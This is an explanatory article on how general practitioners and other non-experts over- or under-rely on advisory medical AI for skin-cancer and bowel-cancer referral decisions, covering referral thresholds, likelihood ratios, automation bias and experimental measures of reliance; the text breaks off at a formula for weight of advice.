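# Over-reliance on advisory medical AI by non-experts, and the trade-off with fewer hospital referrals

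## Advisory medical AI and the decision to refer

Advisory medical AI is software that gives a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to a person, who is often not a specialist in the problem. A typical user is a general practitioner (GP) examining a mole that a 55-year-old man thinks has grown. The GP finds its outline irregular, is unsure about it and takes a close-up photograph, which the software labels "benign". The GP can still refer the man urgently to a hospital dermatologist, or can send him home with reassurance and safety-netting, which means telling him which changes should bring him back, and when. Reassurance spares him a hospital visit if the label is right, but leaves a melanoma, one of the most dangerous skin cancers, untreated if it is wrong.

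### What the software takes in and gives out

DermaSensor, a handheld device for American doctors who are not dermatologists, is an example of an advisory system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described it in a January 2024 decision summary, which Innolitics hosts as *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* The doctor rests a fibre-optic tip on the lesion. A lamp sends white light into the skin, the probe collects the light that scatters back, and a classifier trained on earlier lesions checks the spectrum for signs of the three common skin cancers. The screen then shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". An "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles those from malignant lesions.

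The device measures only light, so only the doctor can take into account the mole's history and the patient's other skin and earlier illnesses. This is reflected in the FDA's conditions, under which doctors are to use the device only on lesions they already find suspicious, together with everything else they know, and not as a replacement for clinical judgement.

Other advisory systems work from photographs or typed symptoms. General-purpose chatbots also count as advisory systems when a doctor asks them for an opinion. Allen, in *GenAI and clinical decision making in general practice* (2026), reports that GPs increasingly ask chatbots for second opinions on skin photographs, though he calls this anecdotal and says there is almost no data on such use. Some systems advise patients directly. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*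 (2026) describes a tool in the NHS app that asks about symptoms and directs people to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care.

An autonomous system may use the same kind of input, but its output takes effect without a person reviewing the case. DERM, the standard British example, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions after a GP has referred the patient. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, describes how it works in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). A patient whose lesion DERM labels benign leaves the urgent cancer pathway with a written result and advice on when to seek further care, while a dermatologist reviews the lesions it labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Hospitals can also have a clinician check the benign results. The same algorithm can therefore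 be autonomous in one hospital and advisory in another, depending on whether a clinician must agree before its output takes effect.

If an autonomous system mislabels a cancer as benign, the patient is sent home, but an advisory system's error has that result only if the clinician accepts the label or had already reached the same wrong view alone. Savings also depend on the clinician, since a correct "benign" label saves nothing if the clinician refers the patient anyway. The software's accuracy on its own therefore doesn't determine how many patients with cancer are sent home or how much is saved.

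### Non-experts as gatekeepers

"Non-expert" describes a person's skill at a particular task. A GP examining a mole is an expert in general practice but may be close to a novice at reading skin lesions. Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019), in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care*, note that most skin lesions are first seen in primary care, where melanomas are rare and hard to tell from harmless lesions. Dermatologists use a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin, but it may work no better than the naked eye when the user is untrained. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) surveyed 50 GPs for *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights and Factors to Prevent the Passive Adherence of GPs*. They found that 70% had not used a dermatoscope in the previous year, and the GPs rated their confidence in dermatology at 51.5 out of 100 on average.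 A dermatologist might be similarly unsure about reading a heart tracing. Patients are non-experts at nearly all diagnosis, though they know best how long a mole has been there.

In the NHS the GP is also a gatekeeper, who makes the first assessment and decides which route, if any, the patient takes to a specialist. The fast route is the urgent suspected cancer referral, formerly known as the two-week wait. NICE gives GPs a weighted checklist for pigmented lesions. GPnotebook's *Skin cancer (NICE guidance for urgent referral guidance for suspected cancer)* lists two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour, with an urgent referral at three points or more. The mole in the consultation above has grown and has an irregular outline, so it scores four. NICE set its referral criteria low, at roughly a 3% chance of cancer, so GPs who follow them will mostly refer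 people who turn out not to have it.

### What referrals cost and what they find

Dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care, according to NICE. About 60% (some 720,000) are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and specialists confirm cancer in 6% of those (about 43,000).

The other 94% of referrals should probably not be counted as waste, because urgent referrals found more cancers as their number rose. NHS England's *Urgent suspected cancer referrals* defines the conversion rate as the share of urgent referrals that lead to a cancer diagnosis, and the detection rate as the share of patients starting a first cancer treatment who came in through an urgent referral. According to NHS England's statistics, urgent skin referrals rose from 371 to 1,345 per 100,000 people between the years ending March 2010 and March 2023. Conversion fell from 8.3%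 to 6.2%, but detection rose from 46.9% to 67.4%. Multiplying referrals by conversion gives about 31 cancers per 100,000 people found by this route at the start and 83 at the end. That is roughly one more cancer for every 19 extra referrals, about two-thirds of the old rate of one in 12. Skin cancer also became more common over those years, so greater readiness to refer does not explain the whole increase.

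Each referral places a burden on the patient. Most people get the all-clear at their first appointment, as NHS England's *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022) describes, but until then they wonder whether they have cancer, and 5% of patients wait 27 days or longer to be seen. If the specialist cannot rule out cancer by looking, the patient is told that the lesion might be malignant, has it cut out and waits again for the laboratory result. In 2023/24, 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people on the urgent skin pathway in England had no answer within the 28-day standard, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

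Unnecessary urgent referrals also delay care for other patients. NICE cites a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments and a workforce of 659 consultants, with 159 full-time posts vacant. Urgent referrals are seen first, so people with painful inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis wait longer, as do some people with cancer. About a third of patients with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma (the second most common skin cancer) do not come through an urgent pathway, according to NHS England, and those whose melanoma is found through a routine referral may face delays. GPs thus make urgent referrals for a great many harmless lesions but not for a good number of dangerous ones. Good advice could, in principle, correct both errors.

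### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or clinician flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom they clear. The table below applies a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% to 1,000 lesions, 60 of which are cancers. Both rates are invented but within the range that NICE reports for DERM, and the proportion of cancers is the national figure for urgent referrals.

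| Software's result | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 282 | 339 |
| Labelled benign | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A GP looking at a result needs to know how often that kind of result is right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, which is 57 of 339, or 17%. The negative predictive value is the share of "benign" labels that are correct, which is 658 of 661, or 99.5%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 60 of the 1,000 lesions are cancer. A program that labelled every lesion "benign" would be right in 94% of cases and would miss every cancer.

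Predictive values also depend on the setting, so one measured in a hospital clinic cannot be applied directly to a GP's surgery. GPs see moles before anyone has sorted them, so a smaller proportion are cancerous. If 2% were cancerous, the same software would flag 19 cancers and 294 harmless lesions per thousand moles, and only 6% of its warnings would be correct.

Designers can trade sensitivity against specificity by changing the software's threshold for flagging a case. In its main study, DermaSensor flagged 95.5% of the high-risk lesions and cleared only 20.7% of the others. In its summary, as copied by Innolitics, the FDA defends this low specificity by saying that the benefit of finding skin cancers outweighs the risk of excess referrals. Such a device guards mainly against missed cancers and can avoid few referrals, even if doctors always follow it.

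### When a referral is unnecessary

A referral is unnecessary if, by a stated standard, the patient did not need it. A referral may have been necessary even if the patient turns out not to have cancer, because the GP had to decide before anyone knew that.

In *Do suspected cancer pathway referrals to dermatology meet the NICE criteria for referral?*, O'Neill, Sharma and Shahidullah (2024) judged 100 consecutive urgent skin referrals against the NICE criteria and found that 68 met them. Of the 32 that did not, none turned out to be melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, though one was a basal cell carcinoma on the tip of the nose that should have qualified. By this standard about a third of the referrals were unnecessary, compared with 94% if every referral without a confirmed cancer is counted as unnecessary. They conclude that querying or rejecting such referrals before the appointment would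 carry little risk. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and finding neither cancer among 32 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 9%.

O'Neill and colleagues point out that the 6% counts melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma but not basal cell carcinoma, which makes up about 72% of skin cancers in England, according to NHS England. Basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads and seldom needs urgent referral, but it does need treating. Some of the 94% therefore had a cancer that justified seeing a specialist, though less urgently.

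Whether avoiding a referral counts as a benefit depends on the standard used to judge the referral. The mole in the consultation scores four points, so an urgent referral would be correct under the NICE criteria even if a dermatologist cleared it in a minute. If the GP drops that referral on the software's advice and the mole proves harmless, the hospital has one more appointment to offer, but the GP has avoided a referral that was justified under the NICE criteria. Claims that a system cuts "unnecessary" referrals are therefore hard to interpret without a stated standard.

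### Four outcomes of advice

A person can follow or reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose again that the label is "benign". If the label is right and the GP follows it, the patient avoids a hospital visit. If it is right and the GP refers anyway, the patient makes an unnecessary visit. Rejecting right advice and keeping a wrong judgement is under-reliance. If the label is wrong and the GP refers anyway, the GP has caught the software's mistake. If it is wrong and the GP follows it, the GP does not refer a patient who has cancer.

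That last outcome is over-reliance if the GP's own judgement or the available evidence, arguably including a checklist score of four, should have prevailed. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence. A GP who had no reason to doubt the label was unlucky rather than over-reliant, and one who would have reassured the patient without any software made a mistake that the software did not cause. Wrong advice can also lead to an unnecessary referral, if the GP follows a false "malignant" label on a harmless lesion.

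Micocci and colleagues observed these outcomes by asking their 50 GPs for a decision on each lesion twice, before and after showing them the output of a fictitious AI. When the AI gave correct advice on two everyday benign lesions, the share of correct management plans rose from 62% to 84%. The share fell from 76% (38 GPs) to 46% (23 GPs) on a malignant lesion that the AI labelled benign, and from 32% to 4% on a benign lesion that it labelled malignant. Each of the wrong-advice results rests on a single lesion, three-quarters of the GPs had under five years' experience, and three of the authors worked for Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM. The effects may differ in size elsewhere, but the same GPs improved with correct advice and got worse with wrong advice, and the shifts were large in both directions.

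Suppose that GPs would have referred all 1,000 patients in the table on their own, but now follow every "benign" label. They keep 658 people with harmless lesions out of hospital, along with 3 people who have cancer. If they follow only half of the labels, chosen at random, they keep out 329 people with harmless lesions and one or two with cancer. Following more or fewer labels changes both numbers in proportion, so GPs still avoid about 220 referrals for harmless lesions for each cancer they miss. This ratio improves only if they reject the three wrong labels more readily than the 658 right ones. To do that, they need either evidence the software did not have, such as the patient's account of how the mole has changed, or more skill at reading skin lesions, but they consulted the software because they lacked that skill.

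## How a risk estimate becomes a referral

Two GPs can examine the same mole, agree that it is probably harmless and still differ on whether to refer the patient, because one refers whenever cancer is possible and the other waits for stronger evidence. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separately measures how well a person distinguishes cases that need action from those that do not (discrimination) and how readily the person acts (response bias). *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to GPs' decisions about urgent suspected cancer referrals.

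An invented example shows how much response bias matters. Suppose a GP reduces everything about a lesion to one level of suspicion and refers the patient when it passes a cut-off. Cancers arouse more suspicion than harmless lesions on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, with the averages two standard deviations apart, a GP whose cut-off is midway between them refers 84% of the cancers and 16% of the harmless lesions. A colleague who is equally good at telling the groups apart but uses a lower cut-off might refer 98% of the cancers and 50% of the harmless lesions. Among 1,000 lesions that include 60 cancers, the first GP misses about 10 cancers and refers 150 harmless lesions, while the colleague misses one or two cancers and refers 470 harmless lesions.

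Advisory software could change either how well GPs tell cancers from harmless lesions or the level of risk at which they refer, and a fall in referrals does not show which has changed. If GPs tell them apart better, they refer fewer harmless lesions and at least as many cancers. If the software has only made them less ready to refer, they refer fewer of both.

Readiness to refer seems to be a fairly stable trait. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier studies of the same 165 GPs, about a year apart, one on possible bowel cancer and one on possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. GPs' readiness to refer correlated substantially between the two studies, but their discrimination did not. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney, 2020) reports the bowel study, which used 48 short patient descriptions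 written by the researchers, half with a cancer risk above 3% and half below. These patients were hypothetical, but the 2025 paper also cites an analysis of national referral data in which practices' thresholds accounted for more of the missed cancers than their discrimination did. Software that gives every GP the same accurate risk may therefore leave much of the variation in referrals unchanged.

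### The referral threshold

The referral threshold is the probability of disease above which a clinician refers. Pauker and Kassirer worked out where such a threshold should lie for treatment decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algebra, which also works for referral.

Let p be the probability that the patient has cancer. Let B be the benefit of referring a patient who has it, meaning how much better off that patient is than if the GP had not referred. Let H be the harm of referring a patient who does not have it, again compared with not referring. On average a referral does p × B of good and (1 − p) × H of harm. The two are equal when

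p = H / (H + B)

and the GP should refer when p is higher than this. Only the ratio of B to H matters. If they are equal the threshold is 50%, and if B is nine times H it is 10%. The formula leaves open whose harm goes into H. A GP who counts the appointment that another patient loses will arrive at a higher threshold than one who counts only the worry and inconvenience of the patient in the room.

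The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because 80/20 is 4. The same calculation for NICE's 3% threshold is 97/3, which implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as harmful as referring someone without cancer.

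The 32-to-1 ratio is inferred from NICE's 3% threshold, and NICE did not state it as a valuation. According to the full guideline, NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), few of the earlier referral criteria corresponded to a risk below 5%, which implies a ratio of 19 to 1. The committee wanted a lower threshold so that more people with cancer would get an early diagnosis, and it put patients' views at the centre of the decision. It weighed this against the cost of more investigations, their side effects and the anxiety they cause. Without strong health-economic evidence to guide it, the committee settled on 3%, believing that this would not overwhelm services. In a later reply to stakeholders, *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table*, NICE called the approach consensus-based and pragmatic. The ratio therefore reflects a committee's compromise, and a better-informed committee could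 have arrived at a different one.

The committee reasoned about benefit as the formula suggests. It set lower thresholds for children, without giving a number, because they have more years of life to gain from a cure. It considered varying the adult threshold by how deadly each cancer is, but kept it at 3% throughout because for many of the deadliest cancers it found no evidence that earlier detection helps.

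Small changes in the threshold can have very different effects on the number of referrals. In *The impact of changing risk thresholds*, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 150,921 adults in England for features of 11 cancers, excluding skin cancer. A follow-up paper, *Incidence of ‘Low-Risk but Not No-Risk’ Features of Cancer*, reports that lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would make 8% more people eligible for urgent referral, but lowering it to 1% would make 136% more eligible. Many common symptoms evidently carry a risk between 1% and 2%.

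NICE's 3% threshold is also harder to apply when the risk estimate comes from software, because the 3% is an average for everyone with a given symptom and an individual's risk may be far above or below it. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give the example of CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Women at or above the usual cut-off of 35 units have an average risk of 9%, but a woman whose result is exactly 35 has a risk of about 1%. Risk also depends on age. At 38 units, the estimated risk is 0.6% for a woman of 45 and 3.1% for a woman of 70.

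A system that estimates each person's own risk and applies a 3% cut-off would therefore clear some patients whom the guideline now sends to hospital. Nicholson and colleagues think this could use appointments more efficiently, and they would let the threshold vary with the cost and harm of the investigation that follows. That seems right in principle, since a cheap and harmless test lowers H. But the guideline's 3% is a group average, so a GP who applies 3% to individual risk instead makes referral harder for the lower-risk patients in each group. NICE's April 2026 update introduced age-based cut-offs for CA125 but still relied on the 3% average for a new recommendation on unexplained weight loss.

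### What a "benign" label does to the probability

The threshold applies to the probability after the GP has taken the software's result into account. How much a result should change the GP's estimate depends on the result's likelihood ratio, which compares how often that result occurs in people with the disease and in people without it.

Software with the 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity used earlier labels 5% of cancers and 70% of harmless lesions "benign", so the likelihood ratio of that label is 0.05/0.70, or 0.071. A GP who puts the risk of cancer at 6% before seeing the label starts from odds (the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer) of 6/94, or 0.064. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.0046, a probability of about 0.5%. This is well under the 3% threshold, so the GP can reasonably keep the patient out of hospital, with safety-netting.

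Now suppose the GP puts the risk at 40% because the mole has doubled in size and started to bleed. The starting odds are 40/60, or 0.67, and the same label lowers them to 0.048, a probability of about 4.5%, or one in 22 such patients. The "benign" label is probably correct, but the GP should still refer the patient.

The break-even point is a starting suspicion of about 30%, which a "benign" label lowers to almost exactly the 3% threshold. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or 3.2, which is enough to raise a suspicion of about 1% to the same threshold.

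| GP's suspicion beforehand | After "benign" | After a flag | Correct decision at a 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.04% | 1.6% | Do not refer, whatever the result |
| 2% | 0.15% | 6% | Refer only if flagged |
| 6% | 0.5% | 17% | Refer only if flagged |
| 30% | 3% | 58% | Borderline if labelled benign |
| 40% | 4.5% | 68% | Refer, whatever the result |

For this software and threshold, then, the result should affect the decision only when the GP's own suspicion is between about 1% and 30%. Outside that range, a GP who follows the label gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies. A blanket instruction to trust or distrust the software would not work, because the same label can be good grounds for reassurance in one patient but not in another.

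### When the GP and the software make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes, perhaps very wrongly, that the software's error rates are the same whatever the GP thinks of the lesion. A melanoma with little pigment can look harmless to a GP, and for the same reason it may look harmless to software trained on photographs. The 95% sensitivity is an average over all the cancers in a test set, including the obvious ones that a GP would have referred anyway.

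Suppose the software catches only 60% of the cancers that look as harmless as the lesion the GP is examining. The likelihood ratio of a "benign" label is then 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, and a starting risk of 6% falls only to 3.5%, so the GP should refer. With the average figures, the risk fell to 0.5% and the GP could reassure the patient. For a patient starting at 6%, referral becomes the right choice once the software misses more than about a third of cancers of that type, and neither the GP nor the patient is likely to know whether it does.

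Overlap can also make a label stronger evidence than the software's average accuracy suggests. If the software almost never misses a cancer that looks alarming, a "benign" label on an alarming mole is stronger evidence than the standard calculation assumes. To know whether to give a label more or less weight, a GP would need the software's accuracy at each level of GP suspicion, which a single pair of figures for sensitivity and specificity doesn't provide.

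The calculation is safer when the GP's suspicion rests on information the software has not used, such as the patient's account of how the mole has changed. If the GP is worried only by the irregular outline in the photograph, which the software has already used, multiplying the GP's suspicion by the software's result counts the outline twice.

### What GPs did with a cancer risk score

The calculation also needs a reasonable starting probability, which GPs often lack. In Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, 157 GPs estimated the risk of bowel cancer for 20 invented patients. Their estimates were too high in 70% of cases and too low in 23%, judged against QCancer, a calculator built from the records of British GP patients. QCancer uses age, sex, habits and symptoms to calculate the probability of undiagnosed cancer.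 It doesn't recommend whether to refer, so the GP still has to choose the threshold for referral.

In their 2025 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues adapted a set of these vignettes to find out how GPs combine such a score with their own values. They recruited 200 GPs in England, including seven trainees, with an average of 12 years' experience. After three practice cases, each GP read nine descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. QCancer estimated the risk at 1% to 2% for three of the patients, 5% to 9% for another three and 21% to 40% for the remaining three.

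For each patient, the GP rated the likelihood of a referral on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and then rated the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. The team asked about referral first because they wanted the GP's intuitive response, before an explicit risk estimate could shape it. The GP then saw the same description again with the QCancer score and a reminder of their own answers, which they could change. The GPs knew how the algorithm's developers had built and tested it.

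Three-quarters of the referral answers stayed the same. Among the rest, GPs moved towards not referring 268 times and towards referring 176 times. They changed their risk ratings more often, lowering them 429 times and raising them 195 times. The average shifts were statistically significant but small, at 0.06 of a step on the referral scale and 0.14 on the risk scale. The share of answers in favour of referring ("likely" or "highly likely") fell only slightly, from 64.9% to 64.2%. Most of the change came from GPs who had been uncertain. The share of uncertain answers fell from 16.2% to 13.1%, while the share against referring rose from 18.9% to 22.7%. If these answers had been real decisions, the score would have resolved many doubts but prevented very few referrals that GPs had already decided to make.

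After considering the nine patients, the GPs rated the benefits and harms of urgent referral at each level of risk for the patient, for the NHS or society, and for themselves or their practice. Expected benefit to the patient predicted referral most strongly. Each extra step on its four-step scale was associated with a move of 0.30 of a step towards referring, compared with 0.18 for benefit to the NHS or society. Each extra step of harm was associated with a move away from referring, of 0.14 of a step for harm to the NHS or society and 0.09 for harm to the patient. Benefits and harms to the GP or their practice made no detectable difference, though Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that GPs answering hypothetical questions may not feel the pressures of a real practice.

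GPs also rated, out of 100, how bad it would be to miss a patient who needed referral and to refer one who did not. They rated missing a patient worse by a median of 65 points, and GPs with a wider gap referred more. The researchers found no evidence that the score weakened the influence of these values, although the associations with benefits and harms were slightly smaller after GPs had seen it. Because GPs gave their ratings after making their decisions, some may have adjusted the ratings to fit, so the study cannot establish that the values caused the referrals.

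The GPs were asked how many urgent referrals of people without cancer would be acceptable to find one cancer, which is close to asking directly how much worse they consider a missed cancer than an extra referral. The median answer was 33, almost exactly what the 3% threshold implies, and Kostopoulou and colleagues also explain 3% as 33 referrals for each diagnosis. But the mean was 43, a sixth of the GPs would accept 90 or more, and the answers clustered around round numbers such as 20 and 50. The answers also did not predict how the GPs had treated the nine patients. GPs clearly think a missed cancer is much worse than an extra referral, but they do not seem to have a specific number in mind for how much worse.

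### Whether the referrals became more appropriate

Kostopoulou and colleagues counted an answer as appropriate if the GP leaned towards referring a patient whose QCancer score was above 3%, or against referring one whose score was below 3%. If "uncertain" answers are excluded, the share of appropriate answers rose from 84.6% to 86.5%, which just missed statistical significance, though a Bayesian analysis gave moderate support for a real improvement. If they are counted as inappropriate, the share rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, which was clearly significant.

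The larger gain therefore comes mostly from GPs being less uncertain. That has some value, but an uncertain GP in a surgery can order a blood test or see the patient again in a week, so counting uncertainty as an error is harsh. The scores also depend on which patients were selected. Six of the nine were above 3%, so a GP who answered "likely" every time would have scored 67% on the stricter count, only slightly worse than the GPs did unaided.

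The 2022 study found a similar modest gain, from 63% to 68% with "uncertain" responses counted as wrong and from 75% to 77.5% with them excluded, and here both increases were significant. GPs moved at least one point on the referral scale in 26% of cases but switched between referring and not referring in only 3%. Of those 95 switches, 47 were to not referring and 48 were to referring. Half of the GPs had been told how the algorithm was developed and how accurate it was. They liked the algorithm better at the end, but the information had no detectable effect on their decisions. In the second session, at least a day later, the GPs' first estimates were on average 1.6 percentage points closer to QCancer's, so they seem to have learned a little from the feedback.

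GPs in that study were also more willing to add a referral than to drop one. The odds that a GP would change position were almost three times as high when the score was above the GP's own estimate as when it was below. One GP wrote "I often ignored it" about low scores for patients he or she would have referred. Some of this was probably under-reliance, since GPs still leaned towards referral in 68% of cases although only about half of the patients were above 3%. But GPs would also be this cautious if they considered a missed cancer many times worse than an extra referral. When GPs did become less inclined to refer, they had put the risk at 22.6% on average, the score was 3.5%, and they revised their estimate to 7.6%. They had moved most of the way to the score, but their average estimate was still more than twice the 3% threshold.

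Few of the GPs may have known the 3% threshold. Only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it, and NICE's published criteria list ages and symptoms, so GPs don't have to compare a percentage with 3% to use them. A GP given only a score has to decide whether, say, 4% is high enough to refer. A label such as "benign" or DermaSensor's "Monitor" removes that step, because the manufacturer has already chosen a cut-off. A GP who follows the label also adopts the manufacturer's balance between missed cancers and extra referrals, perhaps without knowing what it is. Kostopoulou and colleagues suspect that an explicit recommendation would have put more pressure on their GPs to conform. The much larger changes that Micocci and colleagues saw with skin labels are consistent with that, although their GPs were also less experienced and had a task that GPs find hard.

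The team wrote these vignettes before 2023, when NICE began advising GPs to use a stool test for hidden blood to guide most bowel cancer referrals. A GP today would often have the test result as well as the symptoms.

A more serious limitation is that both studies judged the GPs' answers against the QCancer score they had just seen. An answer counted as appropriate if it fell on the same side of 3% as the score, so moving towards the score could only look like an improvement. Because this standard treated QCancer as always right, the studies could not show whether GPs would follow it when it was wrong.

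## How over-reliance arises and how it is measured

To find out whether people over-rely on software, researchers have to give them some wrong advice and record what they do with it. Several teams have done this with doctors and nurses, and their main results range from 7% of decisions made worse to half of all wrong advice accepted. Much of that difference comes from what each team counted.

### Why people follow wrong advice

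Some people accept the advice instead of examining the evidence themselves. A careful GP would study the outline of the mole in the consultation, ask when it started changing and compare it with the man's other moles before judging it. A GP who has already seen a "benign" label may skip some of these steps. Researchers first described this tendency in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to drugs that the patient did not need.

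*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) suggests that clinicians may also feel that some of the responsibility has passed to the machine, and adds that people reportedly defer most when a machine tells them a case is normal. That would make a false "benign" label the most persuasive kind of wrong advice, though the experiment by Micocci and colleagues suggests the opposite. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), some clinicians worried about colleagues who would use the software as a short cut before thinking about the lesion themselves.

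Even people who look carefully can go wrong, because advice affects what they look for. A GP who expects a harmless mole may notice its even colour and dismiss its ragged edge. Micocci and colleagues suggest that this confirmation bias, the tendency to attend to features that fit the advice, helps explain why GPs in their study followed incorrect AI advice. Anchoring is a similar effect that is easiest to see when the advice is a number. People tend to keep their own estimate too close to a figure they have already seen.

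Checking advice also takes effort. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once. But it also occurs in people with a single task, perhaps because the advice is complicated to verify. A GP can check a recommended drug dose in a reference book in a minute, but checking a "benign" label takes the skill to read the lesion, or a colleague who has it. For a non-expert, verifying the advice may be as hard as doing the task alone, and this is probably the main cause of over-reliance when GPs use such systems.

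A heavy workload leaves less attention for checking, so time pressure should make people rely more on advice. Earlier experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology staff, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds each. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, their reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The AI led them to abandon a correct judgement 19 times in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. These numbers are small, and a countdown on each image poorly imitates a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number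 of people waiting.

People may also become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this as automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, they have several things to do and they are near the end of a shift. A reliable system may also give no warning when a lesion is unlike those in its training data, and may report a low risk with high confidence.

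A GP using the software from the example in earlier sections would get little practice at catching errors. If 2% of moles are cancerous, the software would give about 690 "benign" labels for every thousand moles, and only one would be wrong. A GP who saw 100 such labels a year would meet a wrong one about once in seven years, and might not find out until the patient came back. Experiments cannot easily reproduce such a low error rate, because they need enough errors to study. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues first built up radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Such experiments might therefore underestimate how readily people follow a system whose errors are rare.

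### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) defines commission errors as following incorrect advice despite contradictory information, and omission errors as failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

A GP who reassures a patient because of a false "benign" label makes a commission error. This is true even though the GP does not refer the patient, because the GP is following explicit advice. Other software might search patients' records and show an alert when the risk of cancer exceeds 3%. A patient mentions losing weight, but the GP types this in a form that the software cannot read, and no alert appears. If the GP takes the missing alert as reassurance and does not refer the patient, but would have done so without the software, that is an omission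 error.

Omission errors are probably harder for GPs to guard against. Software of this kind would give no advice about nearly every patient, so a GP could not stop each time to ask whether it had missed something. Omission errors are also harder to study. A researcher can ask for a decision before and after a piece of advice, but when the software gives none, the researcher has to compare people who have the software with people who don't. The experiments in the rest of this section all concern explicit advice, so they measure only commission errors.

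### Two rates of misplaced reliance

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) sorts decisions by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were each right or wrong. Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires four of the eight possible patterns.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
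| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted right advice |

The over-reliance rate is the share of initially right answers that people change to wrong after wrong advice:

over-reliance rate = right answers abandoned / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The under-reliance rate is the share of initially wrong answers that people keep after right advice:

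under-reliance rate = wrong answers kept / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Overall accuracy does not show either rate. Suppose GPs at two practices each judge 100 lesions and get 70 right on their own. The software gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. On average, both the GPs and the software are right on 56 lesions, only the GPs on 14, only the software on 24, and neither on 6. The GPs then see the software's advice and may change their answers where it differs.

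| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 7 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 14% |
| Wrong answers kept | 12 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Under-reliance rate | 50% | 71% |
| Right answers at the end | 75 | 75 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75% at both practices, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. But if the software's mistakes were all cancers labelled benign, the GPs at practice A would have abandoned five more correct cancer referrals than those at practice B. They would also have corrected five more of their own mistakes, which might all have been unnecessary referrals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary referral, but accuracy counts each as one error. Studies should therefore report the rates separately for advice that reassures and advice that warns.

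The rates leave out cases in which the GP's first answer was wrong and the software gave the same one, although the software's agreement may have stopped the GP from looking again. They also require people to answer before seeing the software's answer, and people who have committed to an answer tend to stick to it, which Cabitza and colleagues call self-anchoring. A GP who sees the mole and the label together has no earlier answer to defend, so experiments that ask for one may underestimate over-reliance in everyday use.

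### When the advice is a number

A risk score isn't simply right or wrong, so researchers often measure how far it pulls a person's estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

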